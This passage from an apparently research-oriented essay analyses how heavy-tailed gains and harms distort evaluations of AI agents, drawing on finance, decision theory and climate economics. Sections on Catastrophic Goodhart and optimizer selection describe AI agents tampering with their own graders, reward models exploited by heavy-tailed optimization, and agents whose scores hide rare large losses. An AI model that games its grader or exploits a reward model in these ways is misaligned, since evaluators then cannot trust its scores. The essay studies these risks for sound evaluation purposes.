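The three forecasts describe how likely a behavior is, so a 1.7 percent chance of a rude reply and a 1.7 percent chance of a ruinous payment look the same. The gridworld forecast is a partial exception because it predicts the size of a loss, measured as the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route. However, the game has ten moves, which limits how large that loss can be.

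The method would badly underestimate raw losses with a power-law tail. The invented agent's 1-in-100,000 loss is 50,000 units, and its 1-in-a-million loss is about 340,000. With rarity on a log scale, a straight line through those two points predicts a 1-in-100-million loss of about 920,000 units, but the true figure is 15.8 million.

Using the logarithm of the loss as the score would fix this, but the line would then be the exceedance curve on logarithmic axes, and the evaluator would again need a record of large losses to fit it. Near misses can help estimate how often a harm occurs if each decision has a measurable chance of causing it, but they are much less useful for estimating its severity.

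### Forecasting rare successes

The same approach can forecast at least how often rare successes occur. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast the share of problems a model will solve at least once in k attempts. A "success" can be a correct proof or a harmful answer. They assume the chance of success varies between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the counts of successes and failures. Using 10,000 attempts in total across a set of problems, they predicted results for up to 10,000 attempts per problem much more accurately than earlier methods did.

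The usual earlier method was to fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, which has some basis. For any one problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that averaging over many problems, some of them nearly impossible, produces a power law, which is a straight line on those axes. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the power law may appear only after many attempts. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. After 10 attempts, the second term is only 8 percent of the total. After 100,000, it is nearly all of the total, and the unsolved share is about 350 times the first term. A line fitted to failures near the start of a tail can similarly underestimate failures further out.

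The method also assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved and that no attempt builds on an earlier one, so it doesn't cover an agent that revises its work or an attacker who adapts. Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast for harms, using the estimated risks of 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) presents the closest counterpart to the Gumbel-tail method. It forecasts the highest score that a reward model, a program that rates answers, will give to any of N answers. The method fits the upper tail of a normal distribution to the best answers in a small sample, then predicts a top score of μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 increases E(N) only from 2.5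 to 3.9. By contrast, the invented agent's large gains have α = 1.5, so a hundredfold increase in their number makes the largest about 22 times as big.

Li and colleagues' plots show that a normal tail fits reward scores well, so assuming one may be fine for predicting ratings, but it would be a poor assumption for the value of what an AI system achieves. None of these methods forecasts that value, and no published method appears to do so for AI systems. The top-rated answer may also be a bad one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows that incorrect answers can come to dominate the highest scores as the number of samples grows.

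## How rare gains and selection by score hide rare harms

A system can score well without being worth using. Its worst outcome may not have happened during the trial, one lucky gain may have outweighed all the other results, or someone may have picked the system from many because it scored highest.

### Steady gains paid for with a rare loss

Suppose a system earns 1 unit on every decision but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each time of losing 200,000. The expected loss is 2 units per decision, so the expected net value is −1. A trial of 10,000 decisions will contain no losses 90 percent of the time. Every outcome will then be +1, so the sample standard deviation will be zero and the usual confidence interval will have no width. By the rule of three, showing that the loss is rarer than the break-even rate of 1 in 200,000 would take 600,000 decisions without a loss.

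A rival system that earns 0.9 per decision and never causes a large loss is clearly better, but it would score lower in nine out of ten side-by-side trials. Developers who keep whichever system scores higher will therefore tend to select for hidden losses without meaning to.

Investors have long had this problem with the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of a fund's performance. It divides the fund's average return above a safe interest rate by the standard deviation of those returns, so unusually good years count against the fund. A fund that beats the safe rate by 10, 10, 10 and 50 percentage points in four years has an average of 20, a standard deviation of 20 and a ratio of 1. If it had beaten the safe rate by 12 points in the last year instead of 50, its average would be 10.5, its standard deviation 1 and its ratio 10.5.

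*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do best. In US stock data from 1981 to 1999, this analyst would have made about 64 percent a year in a typical industry and never had a losing year. Yet a fund with such an analyst in every industry would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, while ordinary strategies often show ratios of 1 to 3 on paper.

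They also work out how a manager with no skill can get the highest possible ratio by selling other investors both the chance of very high returns and insurance against crashes. The premiums provide a steady income, but a crash causes a huge loss. To maximize the ratio, the manager should risk the largest losses on the events that people overpay most to insure against, relative to their true probability.

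The hedge fund Integral Investment Management reportedly boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Its strategy included selling insurance against large falls in US share prices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

The team's later paper, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), shows that under certain conditions there is a measure that managers can't game in this way. It resembles the average of a power utility function, which gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. But the measure uses only the fund's past returns, so it can't reflect a crash that hasn't happened yet.

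### Why pay can't separate skill from hidden risk

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) asks whether investors could solve the problem by paying managers differently. It begins with an invented manager called Oz.

1. Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He charges 2 percent of its assets each year, plus 20 percent of any return above the 4 percent that Treasury bills pay.
2. He sells 111 options. Each pays its buyer $1 million if a certain event with a 10 percent chance, such as a large rise in the stock market, happens that year. He sells them for their expected cost of $100,000 each, which brings in about $11 million.
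3. He puts all $111 million into Treasury bills, so he can always pay the buyers.
4. There is a 90 percent chance that the event doesn't happen. The fund is then worth $115.5 million, a return of 15.5 percent before fees.
5. There is a 10 percent chance that it does. Oz pays out $111 million, and his investors have about $4.5 million left.

The fund's expected return before fees is about the same as Treasury bills', so the investors are paying fees for no extra expected return. Oz still has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time are more than $19 million.

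The same trick can copy any good record. Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by a factor x each year, such as 1.03. An unskilled manager with a fund of w dollars sells xw options that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/x. The sale brings in (x − 1)w dollars, so the fund now holds xw, exactly enough to cover the options. With probability 1/x the options expire worthless and the fund has grown by the factor x. Otherwise, paying the option holders empties the fund. The fund survives T years of this with probability 1/x^T.

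| Yearly excess return copied | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A long run of very high returns is still some evidence of skill, because such a record is not as easy to fake for decades as a modest one.

An unskilled manager who copies a skilled manager's 3 percent annual excess return for ten years has a 74 percent chance of collecting the same fees. Postponing all pay until the end doesn't help much. If the market doubles in that time and the manager receives 20 percent of the final excess, the copycat still has a 74 percent chance of earning $13.8 million on a $100 million fund. If managers must invest their own money, the copycat's expected final wealth is 74 percent of the skilled manager's.

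Penalties fail because a fee high enough to attract a skilled manager also attracts a copycat. Suppose managers must deposit $10 million, which they lose if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could have used that money to earn an extra $3.4 million over ten years, and so won't take the job for a smaller fee. At that fee, the copycat has a 74 percent chance of winning $3.4 million and a 26 percent chance of losing $10 million, so he breaks even on average. Both would therefore take the job for any fee above $3.4 million and refuse it for less. This assumes that the copycat doesn't mind risk, and a cautious one would need a higher fee.

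The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Investors also need to see what the managers hold and what strategies they use.

An evaluator who sees only an AI agent's results is in the same position as these investors, but evaluators can often read a log of what the agent did. If an agent finishes its work slightly faster because it never makes backups, its results may look excellent until a disk fails. An evaluator who reads the log can see on the first day that the backups are missing.

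### One gain that outweighs everything else

A rare gain can hide a harm even when the harm occurs during the trial. Suppose a trial of 10,000 decisions by the invented agent in the running example produces these results:

| Source | Total | Per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gains | +10,000 | +1 |
| Nine large gains | +20,000 | +2 |
| One very large gain | +150,000 | +15 |
| One large harm | −60,000 | −6 |
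| Net | +120,000 | +12 |

The average is 12 times the agent's true net value of +1. Without the very large gain, it would be −3.

The gain is real, but the trial gives it far too much weight. Gains of 150,000 or more occur about once in 1.8 million decisions, and in the long run they add only about 0.24 units per decision, compared with 15 in the trial.

Separate records of gains and harms make this easy to see. A single case supplied 83 percent of the total gain. There was one large harm in 10,000 decisions, which is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. That range includes the break-even rate of 1 in 75,000, so the trial has not settled whether the agent is worth using. Reporting the usual confidence interval for the net average, about −20 to +44, would also alert readers to this uncertainty.

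About one trial in 180 would contain a gain this large. An organization that tests several hundred such agents should therefore expect one or two of them to have such a gain, and those agents will probably rank near the top.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, even when every score is accurate on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so somebody who picks that option will be disappointed by that amount on average. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, as Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

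The bias shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. If the three values are 1 unit apart, the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are 2 units apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Heavy tails make the bias larger. Suppose an evaluator tests 30 identical copies of the invented agent on 10,000 decisions each. Every copy has a true net value of +1, but the highest average will typically be about +9. The copy with that average will usually have had, by chance, one gain of 50,000 units or more and no large harm.

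Ranking by score removes some dangerous systems. Suppose half of the 30 agents cause large harms ten times as often as the others, which gives each of these dangerous agents a true net value of −26. A dangerous agent completes the trial without causing a large harm 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the others, so the winner will be dangerous about 29 percent of the time. That is lower than the 50 percent expected from picking at random, but still a large risk. If the dangerous agents also produced large gains twice as often, perhaps because they acted more boldly, one of them would win more often than not, and its true net value would be −23.

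### When the highest scores are mostly error

Being more selective can make things worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write each candidate's score as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the measurement error. They ask what happens to the average true value of candidates that score above t as t rises. They prove that it falls back to the average for all candidates if:

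- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, under which a very large sum of two draws nearly always comes from one of them;
- the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, so that t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

An enormous score must come from either an enormous true value or an enormous error, and under these conditions the error is far more likely. A candidate with an enormous error can reach the top whatever its true value, so the top scorers are no better than a random sample.

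The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that selection achieves nothing, not that it does harm. By contrast, if the errors are independent and have a very light tail, like that of a normal distribution, the average true value of the top scorers rises without limit, as long as true value itself has no maximum.

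The same problem can affect training. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the original to give each of its answers. Suppose the original model's scores follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 1.5. The new model can raise its average score by at least 10 if one in 1,000 of its answers scores above 10,000, which adds about 0.006 to the KL divergence. It can also do so if one in 100,000 scores above 1 million, which adds only 0.00008. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to discourage rare answers with extremely high scores.

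Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models were heavy-tailed and found that they were mostly light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 ordinary generated answers looked roughly normal, although it was unclear whether one model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text were heavy-tailed. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found only slightly higher ones. These results are reassuring, but samples of this size provide little evidence about answers rarer than 1 in 30,000, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

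Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that true value and error probably aren't independent in practice, which may matter more than the tails. In one example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre candidates. As the score cutoff rises, the top scorers' average true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre candidates are the most likely to score very high. With either limit, selection stops helping, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value.

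Selecting by score does active harm if the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the top scorers' average true value falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another case, in which that average falls to the lowest possible value. An agent that tampers with its own grader fits this pattern, since the tampering is bad in itself and raises the score.

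Later experiments suggest that optimization can produce heavy tails that ordinary answers don't show. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first made a reward artificially heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in an answer's probability, prevented the collapse. They then trained a model to attack a reward model with any string of tokens, including nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail without being artificially changed, and the Rényi penalty reduced it.

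Both experiments measured true quality with another reward model rather than human judges. The theory behind the Rényi penalty also assumes tails lighter than any power law, so it does not cover tails like the invented agent's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of this kind of training, still lists the question of when it is safe to optimize an imperfect score as one of the field's most important open problems.

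### When true value is heavy tailed too

Distrusting every outlier would be a mistake. If a few systems are worth far more than the rest, they will be outliers, and a rule that discounts all outliers would reject them. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about training. A stock-trading agent should optimize for profit, which is heavy-tailed, and capping its reward would train it to ignore both huge gains and huge losses.

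Whether selecting by score helps depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. In this example, true value and error are independent and both follow Pareto distributions with a minimum of 1. The error has α = 1.5, and the evaluator keeps only candidates that score above 1,000.

| Tail index of true value | Average true value, all candidates | High scores due mainly to true value | Average true value, high scorers |
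|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 89% | about 5,300 |
| 2 | 2 | 3% | about 63 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.003% | about 1.55 |

When true value has a heavier tail than error, most high scores reflect high true value. When the tail index of true value is 2, 97 percent of the high scores are due to error, but the rest are so valuable that selection still raises the average true value about thirtyfold. When the index is 3, selection barely raises the average. For power laws, the average true value of the top scorers keeps rising with the score threshold as long as the tail index of true value is less than the error's tail index plus 1.

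El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers, for tail indices above 2. They prove that this correlation approaches 1 when true value has the heavier tail. They also state that it turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, but their formula gives a positive correlation when the two indices differ by less than 1. This agrees with the pattern in the table.

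### Checking the winner

Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinking each estimate toward what is typical of similar options, as the Bing researchers recommended for A/B tests. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess of an option's true value is halfway between its score and the average value of similar options.

With heavy tails, the right amount of shrinkage depends on how common large errors are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidates is worth 20, the rest are worth nothing, and 1 in 100 scores is too high by 20. A score of 20 is then correct only 9 percent of the time, so the candidate's expected value is about 1.8. If only 1 in 10,000 scores is wrong, the same score is correct 91 percent of the time and the expected value is about 18. An evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of how common both valuable candidates and large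 errors are. Bing could use its past experiments, but someone comparing five new AI agents has much less data, so the estimate may depend mostly on the prior.

Fresh data can make up for a weak prior. In the case where 1 in 100 scores is wrong, a second score of 20 raises the probability that the candidate is really worth 20 from 9 percent to 91 percent, if the two errors are independent. The evaluator should estimate the winner's value from the new cases alone, because the original score helped select it. Retesting the winner also makes it safer to run small tests of many ideas and keep the best.

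A repeat test does not help if an agent has found a flaw in the grader, because the agent will exploit it again and the second score will be as wrong as the first. Someone has to examine the cases behind the high score and check that the gains exist outside the grading program. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a diagnostic meant to warn of this problem before release by examining the top end of a reward model's scores, but it too requires an independent source of correct answers.

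None of this reveals a harm that has not yet occurred. If the evaluator takes the winner of the 30 identical agents, which scored +9, and retests it on another 10,000 decisions, its score will probably fall to a little above +3. That is still too high, because the new trial will probably contain no large harm either. The system described at the start of this section, which loses 1 unit per decision on average, has a 90 percent chance of passing a second trial. The evaluator is more likely to discover the risk by asking how the winner earns its ordinary gains, then testing it on the decisions where that method could fail.

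## When the expected net value is undefined or rests on unseen cases

Even after correcting for luck and selection, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a system is worth using, because the system's average value can depend on losses larger than any that have occurred. For the invented agent, changing the harm tail's index from 1.2 to 1.1 moves the net value from +1 to −1.5. If the tails are heavy enough, the expected net value may not exist.

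### How an average stops existing

An evaluator who is unsure of the tail index α has to average the expected harm over its possible values. That average can be infinite even if the expected harm is finite at each value. The agent's expected harm is 0.5α/(α − 1) units per decision, which grows without limit as α approaches 1. Suppose every α between some lower limit and 1.4 is equally likely.

| Lower limit for α | Expected net value per decision |
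|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.5 |
| 1.01 | −1.2 |
| 1.001 | −4.0 |
| 1 | minus infinity |

The answer depends on whether α is 1.01 or 1.001, and hardly any dataset could distinguish the two. Doing so would require observing about 50,000 large harms, which would take about 5 billion decisions.

If only the harms have an infinite mean, the expected net value is minus infinity. This value is defined but not useful, because an agent that caused such harms once in 100 billion decisions would get the same score as one that caused them once in 100,000. If the benefits also have an infinite mean, the expected net value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

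The Cauchy distribution is the standard example. Its density at v is

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)),

which is symmetric around zero, with α = 1 in both tails. Zero looks like the obvious average, but the positive outcomes contribute plus infinity and the negative ones minus infinity. If we ignore everything outside −R to R, the rest averages out to zero, however large R is. If we ignore everything outside −R to 10R, the total approaches ln(10)/π, or 0.73. An evaluator who always capped gains ten times as high as harms would also get 0.73, no matter how high both caps were.

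Averaging more data does not help when outcomes follow a standard Cauchy distribution, because the average of any number of independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Half of all single draws fall outside −1 to 1, and 6 percent fall outside −10 to 10. The same percentages apply to averages of a million draws. A running average may look settled for a long time until one enormous outcome shifts it.

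### The Pasadena game

In 2004 the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game, which raises the same problem for decision theory. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player receives 2^n/n dollars if n is odd and pays that amount if n is even.

| Tosses needed | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
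| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

The running total of the last column approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, when we add the entries in this order. But the positive entries alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so the total depends on the order. If we repeatedly take one positive entry and then four negative ones, the total is zero. We can get any other total by choosing a suitable order. The order is only a choice about how to list the outcomes, so it shouldn't affect what the game is worth.

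Nover and Hájek also described the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game in every case. It is plainly the better game, but neither has an expected value, so a theory that compares only expected values can't rank them.

### Comparing options that have no expected value

One reply is to weaken the definition of an expected value. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and Weak Expectations*, proposed valuing a game at its weak expectation, a number w such that, after enough plays, the average payoff is almost certain to be within any chosen distance of w. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, and the Altadena game's is one dollar higher, so the Altadena game is correctly ranked above it. A weak expectation guarantees less than an ordinary one. With an ordinary expectation, the average eventually gets close and stays there, but with only a weak expectation it keeps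 making large departures forever, though they become rarer.

Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. This objection matters less for an agent that makes millions of decisions. The bigger problem for an evaluator is that many distributions have no weak expectation, as Bartha (2016) notes in *Making Do Without Expectations*. A game has a weak expectation only if x × P(|payoff| > x) approaches zero as x grows. The Pasadena game only just meets this condition, and a game with a power-law tail with α of 1 or less does not.

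Another reply, from Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), is to value the difference between two options instead of each option separately. The Altadena game always pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game, so it is better by one dollar. Similarly, if two agents have the same infinite-mean tails but one earns 0.1 units more on every ordinary decision, that agent is better by 0.1.

Relative expectations can therefore help an evaluator choose between two versions of an agent. They do not help an evaluator decide whether to use either version, because using neither gives a certain outcome of zero, so the expected difference is the agent's undefined expected value. They also fail if one version produces 10 percent more large gains and 10 percent more large harms than the other.

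Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that such cases are more than puzzles. Suppose life spreads to settlements so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and each may die out or found another. The total amount of life then has an extremely heavy tail, and we don't know whether that life will be good or bad on average, so its total value has heavy tails on both sides. Even a small probability that this model is right leaves the overall expected value undefined, since a small fraction of infinity is still infinite. Wilkinson simplifies the model to a distribution with α = 1/2 in each tail. He says that averages from this distribution are exactly as spread out as single outcomes, but an average of 100 outcomes is about 100 times as spread out as one.

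Wilkinson's solution, invariant value, removes the same small probability from each end of the distribution, averages the rest, and lets the removed share shrink toward zero. The Cauchy distribution then gets a value of zero. Wilkinson also applies this method to the difference between two options, which allows comparisons that aren't possible with relative expectations.

But the method can make everything except the extremes irrelevant. Suppose both of the invented agent's tails had α = 0.9, with the same frequencies and minimums as before. Very large gains would be about three times as common as harms of the same size, so the agent's invariant value would be plus infinity, even if every decision also caused a million units of harm. Wilkinson acknowledges a similar result for actions that affect the distant future, and calls it surprising. The method also violates the principle of independence,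 under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better.

Some options may also have no expected value to compare. Hájek and Nover point out in *Perplexing expectations* that the standard axioms of decision theory leave the Pasadena game's value open, and suggest that further axioms might settle it. Their later paper, *Complex Expectations*, discusses a proof that any finite values for the Pasadena and Altadena games are consistent with the standard axioms, so someone could value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game without violating them. Evaluators don't have to resolve this dispute. If the evidence points to infinite means for both benefits and harms, they should report that the expected net value is undefined rather than substitute a sample average.

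In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen prefer to assume that utility (the value a person places on an outcome) has both an upper and a lower limit, so that expected utility always exists. The best-known argument about catastrophic risk assumes instead that losses have no limit.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future.

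1. Consumption is 1 today and C in about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. Growth is Y = ln C.
2. Growth follows Y = μ + sZ, where μ is known and Z is a random shock whose distribution is known. The scale s is unknown, and stands for uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.
3. People learn about s from n past observations. Their prior makes large values of s unlikely but never rules them out.
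4. The forecast for Y has to average over the values of s that remain possible. This gives Y a power-law tail for any finite n, even if Z is thin-tailed. If Z is normal, Y follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails.
5. The value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, it quadruples each time consumption halves.
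6. The expected value of that extra unit is therefore proportional to the average of e^(−ηY). As Y falls, this quantity grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only like a power, so the average is infinite.

When η = 2 and s = 1, the probability density at each level of Y can be multiplied by the value of an extra unit there. At 5 units below the center, the product is 0.03 for a normal distribution and 9 for a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. At 20 units below, it is practically zero for the normal distribution but about 120 million for the Student-t. With more observations, this growth starts farther from the center, but it still occurs. When η is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity, so the expected loss has no limit.

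Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite amount, so he set a floor on consumption, based on the rate at which people trade consumption against a risk of death or, in this case, the collapse of civilization. With η = 2, valuing survival at 100 times yearly consumption puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the floor at about 0.1 percent. An extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth at today's level in the first case, and about a million times in the second. By the theorem, the expected value of the extra unit rises without limit as the value of survival does, however much data people have.

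### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives a practical test of whether those conditions hold. A planner decides how far from a fault line to build by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance per year, then repeats the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. If the recommended distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. If it levels off, there is one, though the tail may still matter a great deal.

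Here is the same test applied to the invented agent's net value per decision.

| Ignoring losses rarer than one in | α = 1.2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million decisions | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| 100 million | +1.9 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| 10 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 | −7.7 |
| 1 trillion | +1.2 | −0.2 | −18.5 |
| Ignoring none | +1.0 | −1.5 | minus infinity |

The three tails look almost the same in the first row, which covers the losses that a trial of a million decisions might contain. At α = 1.1, the agent looks worth using until the evaluator includes losses that occur less than once in about 100 billion decisions.

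Nordhaus also points out that a heavy tail alone is not enough for Weitzman's result. For example, if 1/C has a power-law tail, where C is consumption, expected utility is finite as long as the tail index is above η − 1. Weitzman's model puts the power law on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty far more likely. Weitzman's utility function also implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it will hit, which Nordhaus finds unrealistic.

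He also offers evidence that the real tails are limited. He argues from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12 °C. He then measured how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponents were mostly around 4, which he considers too high for the theorem to apply.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70 percent, the estimated exponent was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, so the tail may get heavier further out. The ten-year periods also overlap, so they supply much less information than the same number of independent periods would. All these countries could trade with a world that was still functioning, which they could not do in a global collapse.

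Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had already answered the argument from limits. A ceiling on temperature does not put a known limit on damage, since nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do. Cutting off the tail replaces infinity with a finite number, but the size of that number depends on where and how the analyst makes the cut. Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the model's assumptions, but Weitzman's more important point survives because we can't determine from data which finite number should replace it.

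Other replies concern policy. Nordhaus notes that the theorem includes no policies, and that an unlimited expected loss doesn't justify unlimited spending if nothing can prevent the worst outcomes. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that it is optimal to spend only a finite amount on protection, even where Weitzman's measure applies. One way to see why is to imagine a reserve that guarantees 1 percent of today's consumption whatever happens. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption could then never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today. This argument fails if the catastrophe can destroy the reserve.

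### When the benefit tail is equally heavy

The dismal theorem generally still holds when the benefit tail is as heavy as the harm tail. In Weitzman's model with normal shocks, the upper tail of log consumption is as heavy as the lower one. But when η is above 1, utility has a maximum but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. When η is below 1, utility has a minimum but no maximum, and expected utility is plus infinity. The tails balance only at η = 1, where utility is the logarithm of consumption. The sign of expected utility therefore depends on how people value very large gains and losses, as well as on the probabilities. The theorem concerns the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which is infinite for any η above zero.

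The hypothetical agent's gains and losses are counted in full, so neither has a maximum. If both have infinite means, the expected net value is undefined, even if the two tails are identical. Capping both gains and losses makes it finite, but identical tails cancel only if the caps are also identical.

### Ceilings that nobody has observed

Real losses have a ceiling, which keeps their mean finite. Suppose α is 1.1 and none of the invented agent's harms can exceed 1 billion units. Under the formula for capped means, this limit lowers the average large harm from 550,000 units to about 364,000 and raises the agent's net value from −1.5 to +0.36.

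The choice of ceiling therefore changes the verdict, although the agent would reach the ceiling only about once in 5.4 billion decisions. The agent would break even with a ceiling of 8.5 billion, so an evaluator who sets it at 1 billion will recommend the agent and one who sets it at 10 billion will narrowly reject it. No feasible trial would show which ceiling is right.

| Tail index of harms | Net value with a ceiling of 1 billion | Agent is worth using if the ceiling is below |
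|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.34 | any level |
| 1.1 | +0.36 | 8.5 billion |
| 1.0 | −1.45 | 55 million |
| 0.9 | −4.96 | 10 million |

A ceiling on losses is credible if something enforces it, such as an account that holds only 10 million units and can't borrow. The largest loss so far does not limit future losses, and neither does a round number that an analyst chose to make the average finite. Even an enforced ceiling covers only losses that go through the mechanism enforcing it, so the account's balance would not limit the cost of a lawsuit or a data breach.

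### What an evaluator can report

Weitzman advises economists to present honest sensitivity analyses that cover many assumptions about extreme outcomes. An evaluator can report such an analysis alongside any estimate of net value.

The first is the range of tail assumptions that leave the sign of the expected net value unchanged. After a million decisions, α for the invented agent's harms could still be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 1.9. Uncertainty about its gains matters much less, because varying their α between 1.4 and 1.6 moves the break-even α for harms only between about 1.13 and 1.16. The evaluator could therefore report that the agent is worth using if α for harms is above about 1.14, or if something keeps losses below the limits in the table, but that the trial can't show whether either condition holds.

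The second is the share of the expected total that comes from outcomes larger than any observed. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m and α above 1, the share from outcomes above y is

(m/y)^(α−1).

Suppose the agent's largest loss so far is 900,000 units. If α is 1.2, losses larger than that account for 56 percent of its expected harm. If α is 1.1, they account for 75 percent, and the share approaches 100 percent as α approaches 1. Because α is assumed, the evaluator should report the share for several values of α.

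The two tails will usually also differ a good deal in how much of their expected value lies beyond the largest case observed. After a million decisions, about 10 percent of the expected value of large gains would typically lie beyond the largest gain observed, but 68 percent of the expected harm would lie beyond the largest loss. Reducing the share for harm to 10 percent would take about a million large harms, or 100 billion decisions.

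Sometimes the expected net value has the same sign across the whole range of α. If large harms were known to occur only once in 10 million decisions, and enforced limits kept each loss below 1 billion units, the agent's expected net value would be positive at every α from 0.5 to 1.9. The evaluator could then recommend the agent based on its average value without knowing how heavy its harm tail is.

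## Rules for deciding whether rare gains justify rare harms

An evaluator who knows an agent's expected net value still has to decide whether people should use it. Another system may produce slightly less value on average but never cause a disaster, and many people would prefer it. Whether they are right depends on how badly a disaster would harm its victims, whether the victims could recover, and whether they had agreed to the risk.

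### Two systems and four rules

Suppose a business owner has a fund of 10 million units and needs a system to make a million decisions a year. The owner can choose the invented agent, which has a net value of +1 per decision, or a steady system that earns 0.8 on every decision and never causes a large harm. The owner spends the profits each year, so the fund stays the same size. A loss as large as the fund would bankrupt the owner, but the law would let them keep 1 percent of the fund.

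The owner could choose between the systems by one of four main rules: maximize expected value, maximize expected utility, maximize expected value within a limit on extreme losses, or avoid ruin before considering anything else.

| Rule | Steady system | Invented agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value per decision | +0.8 | +1 | agent |
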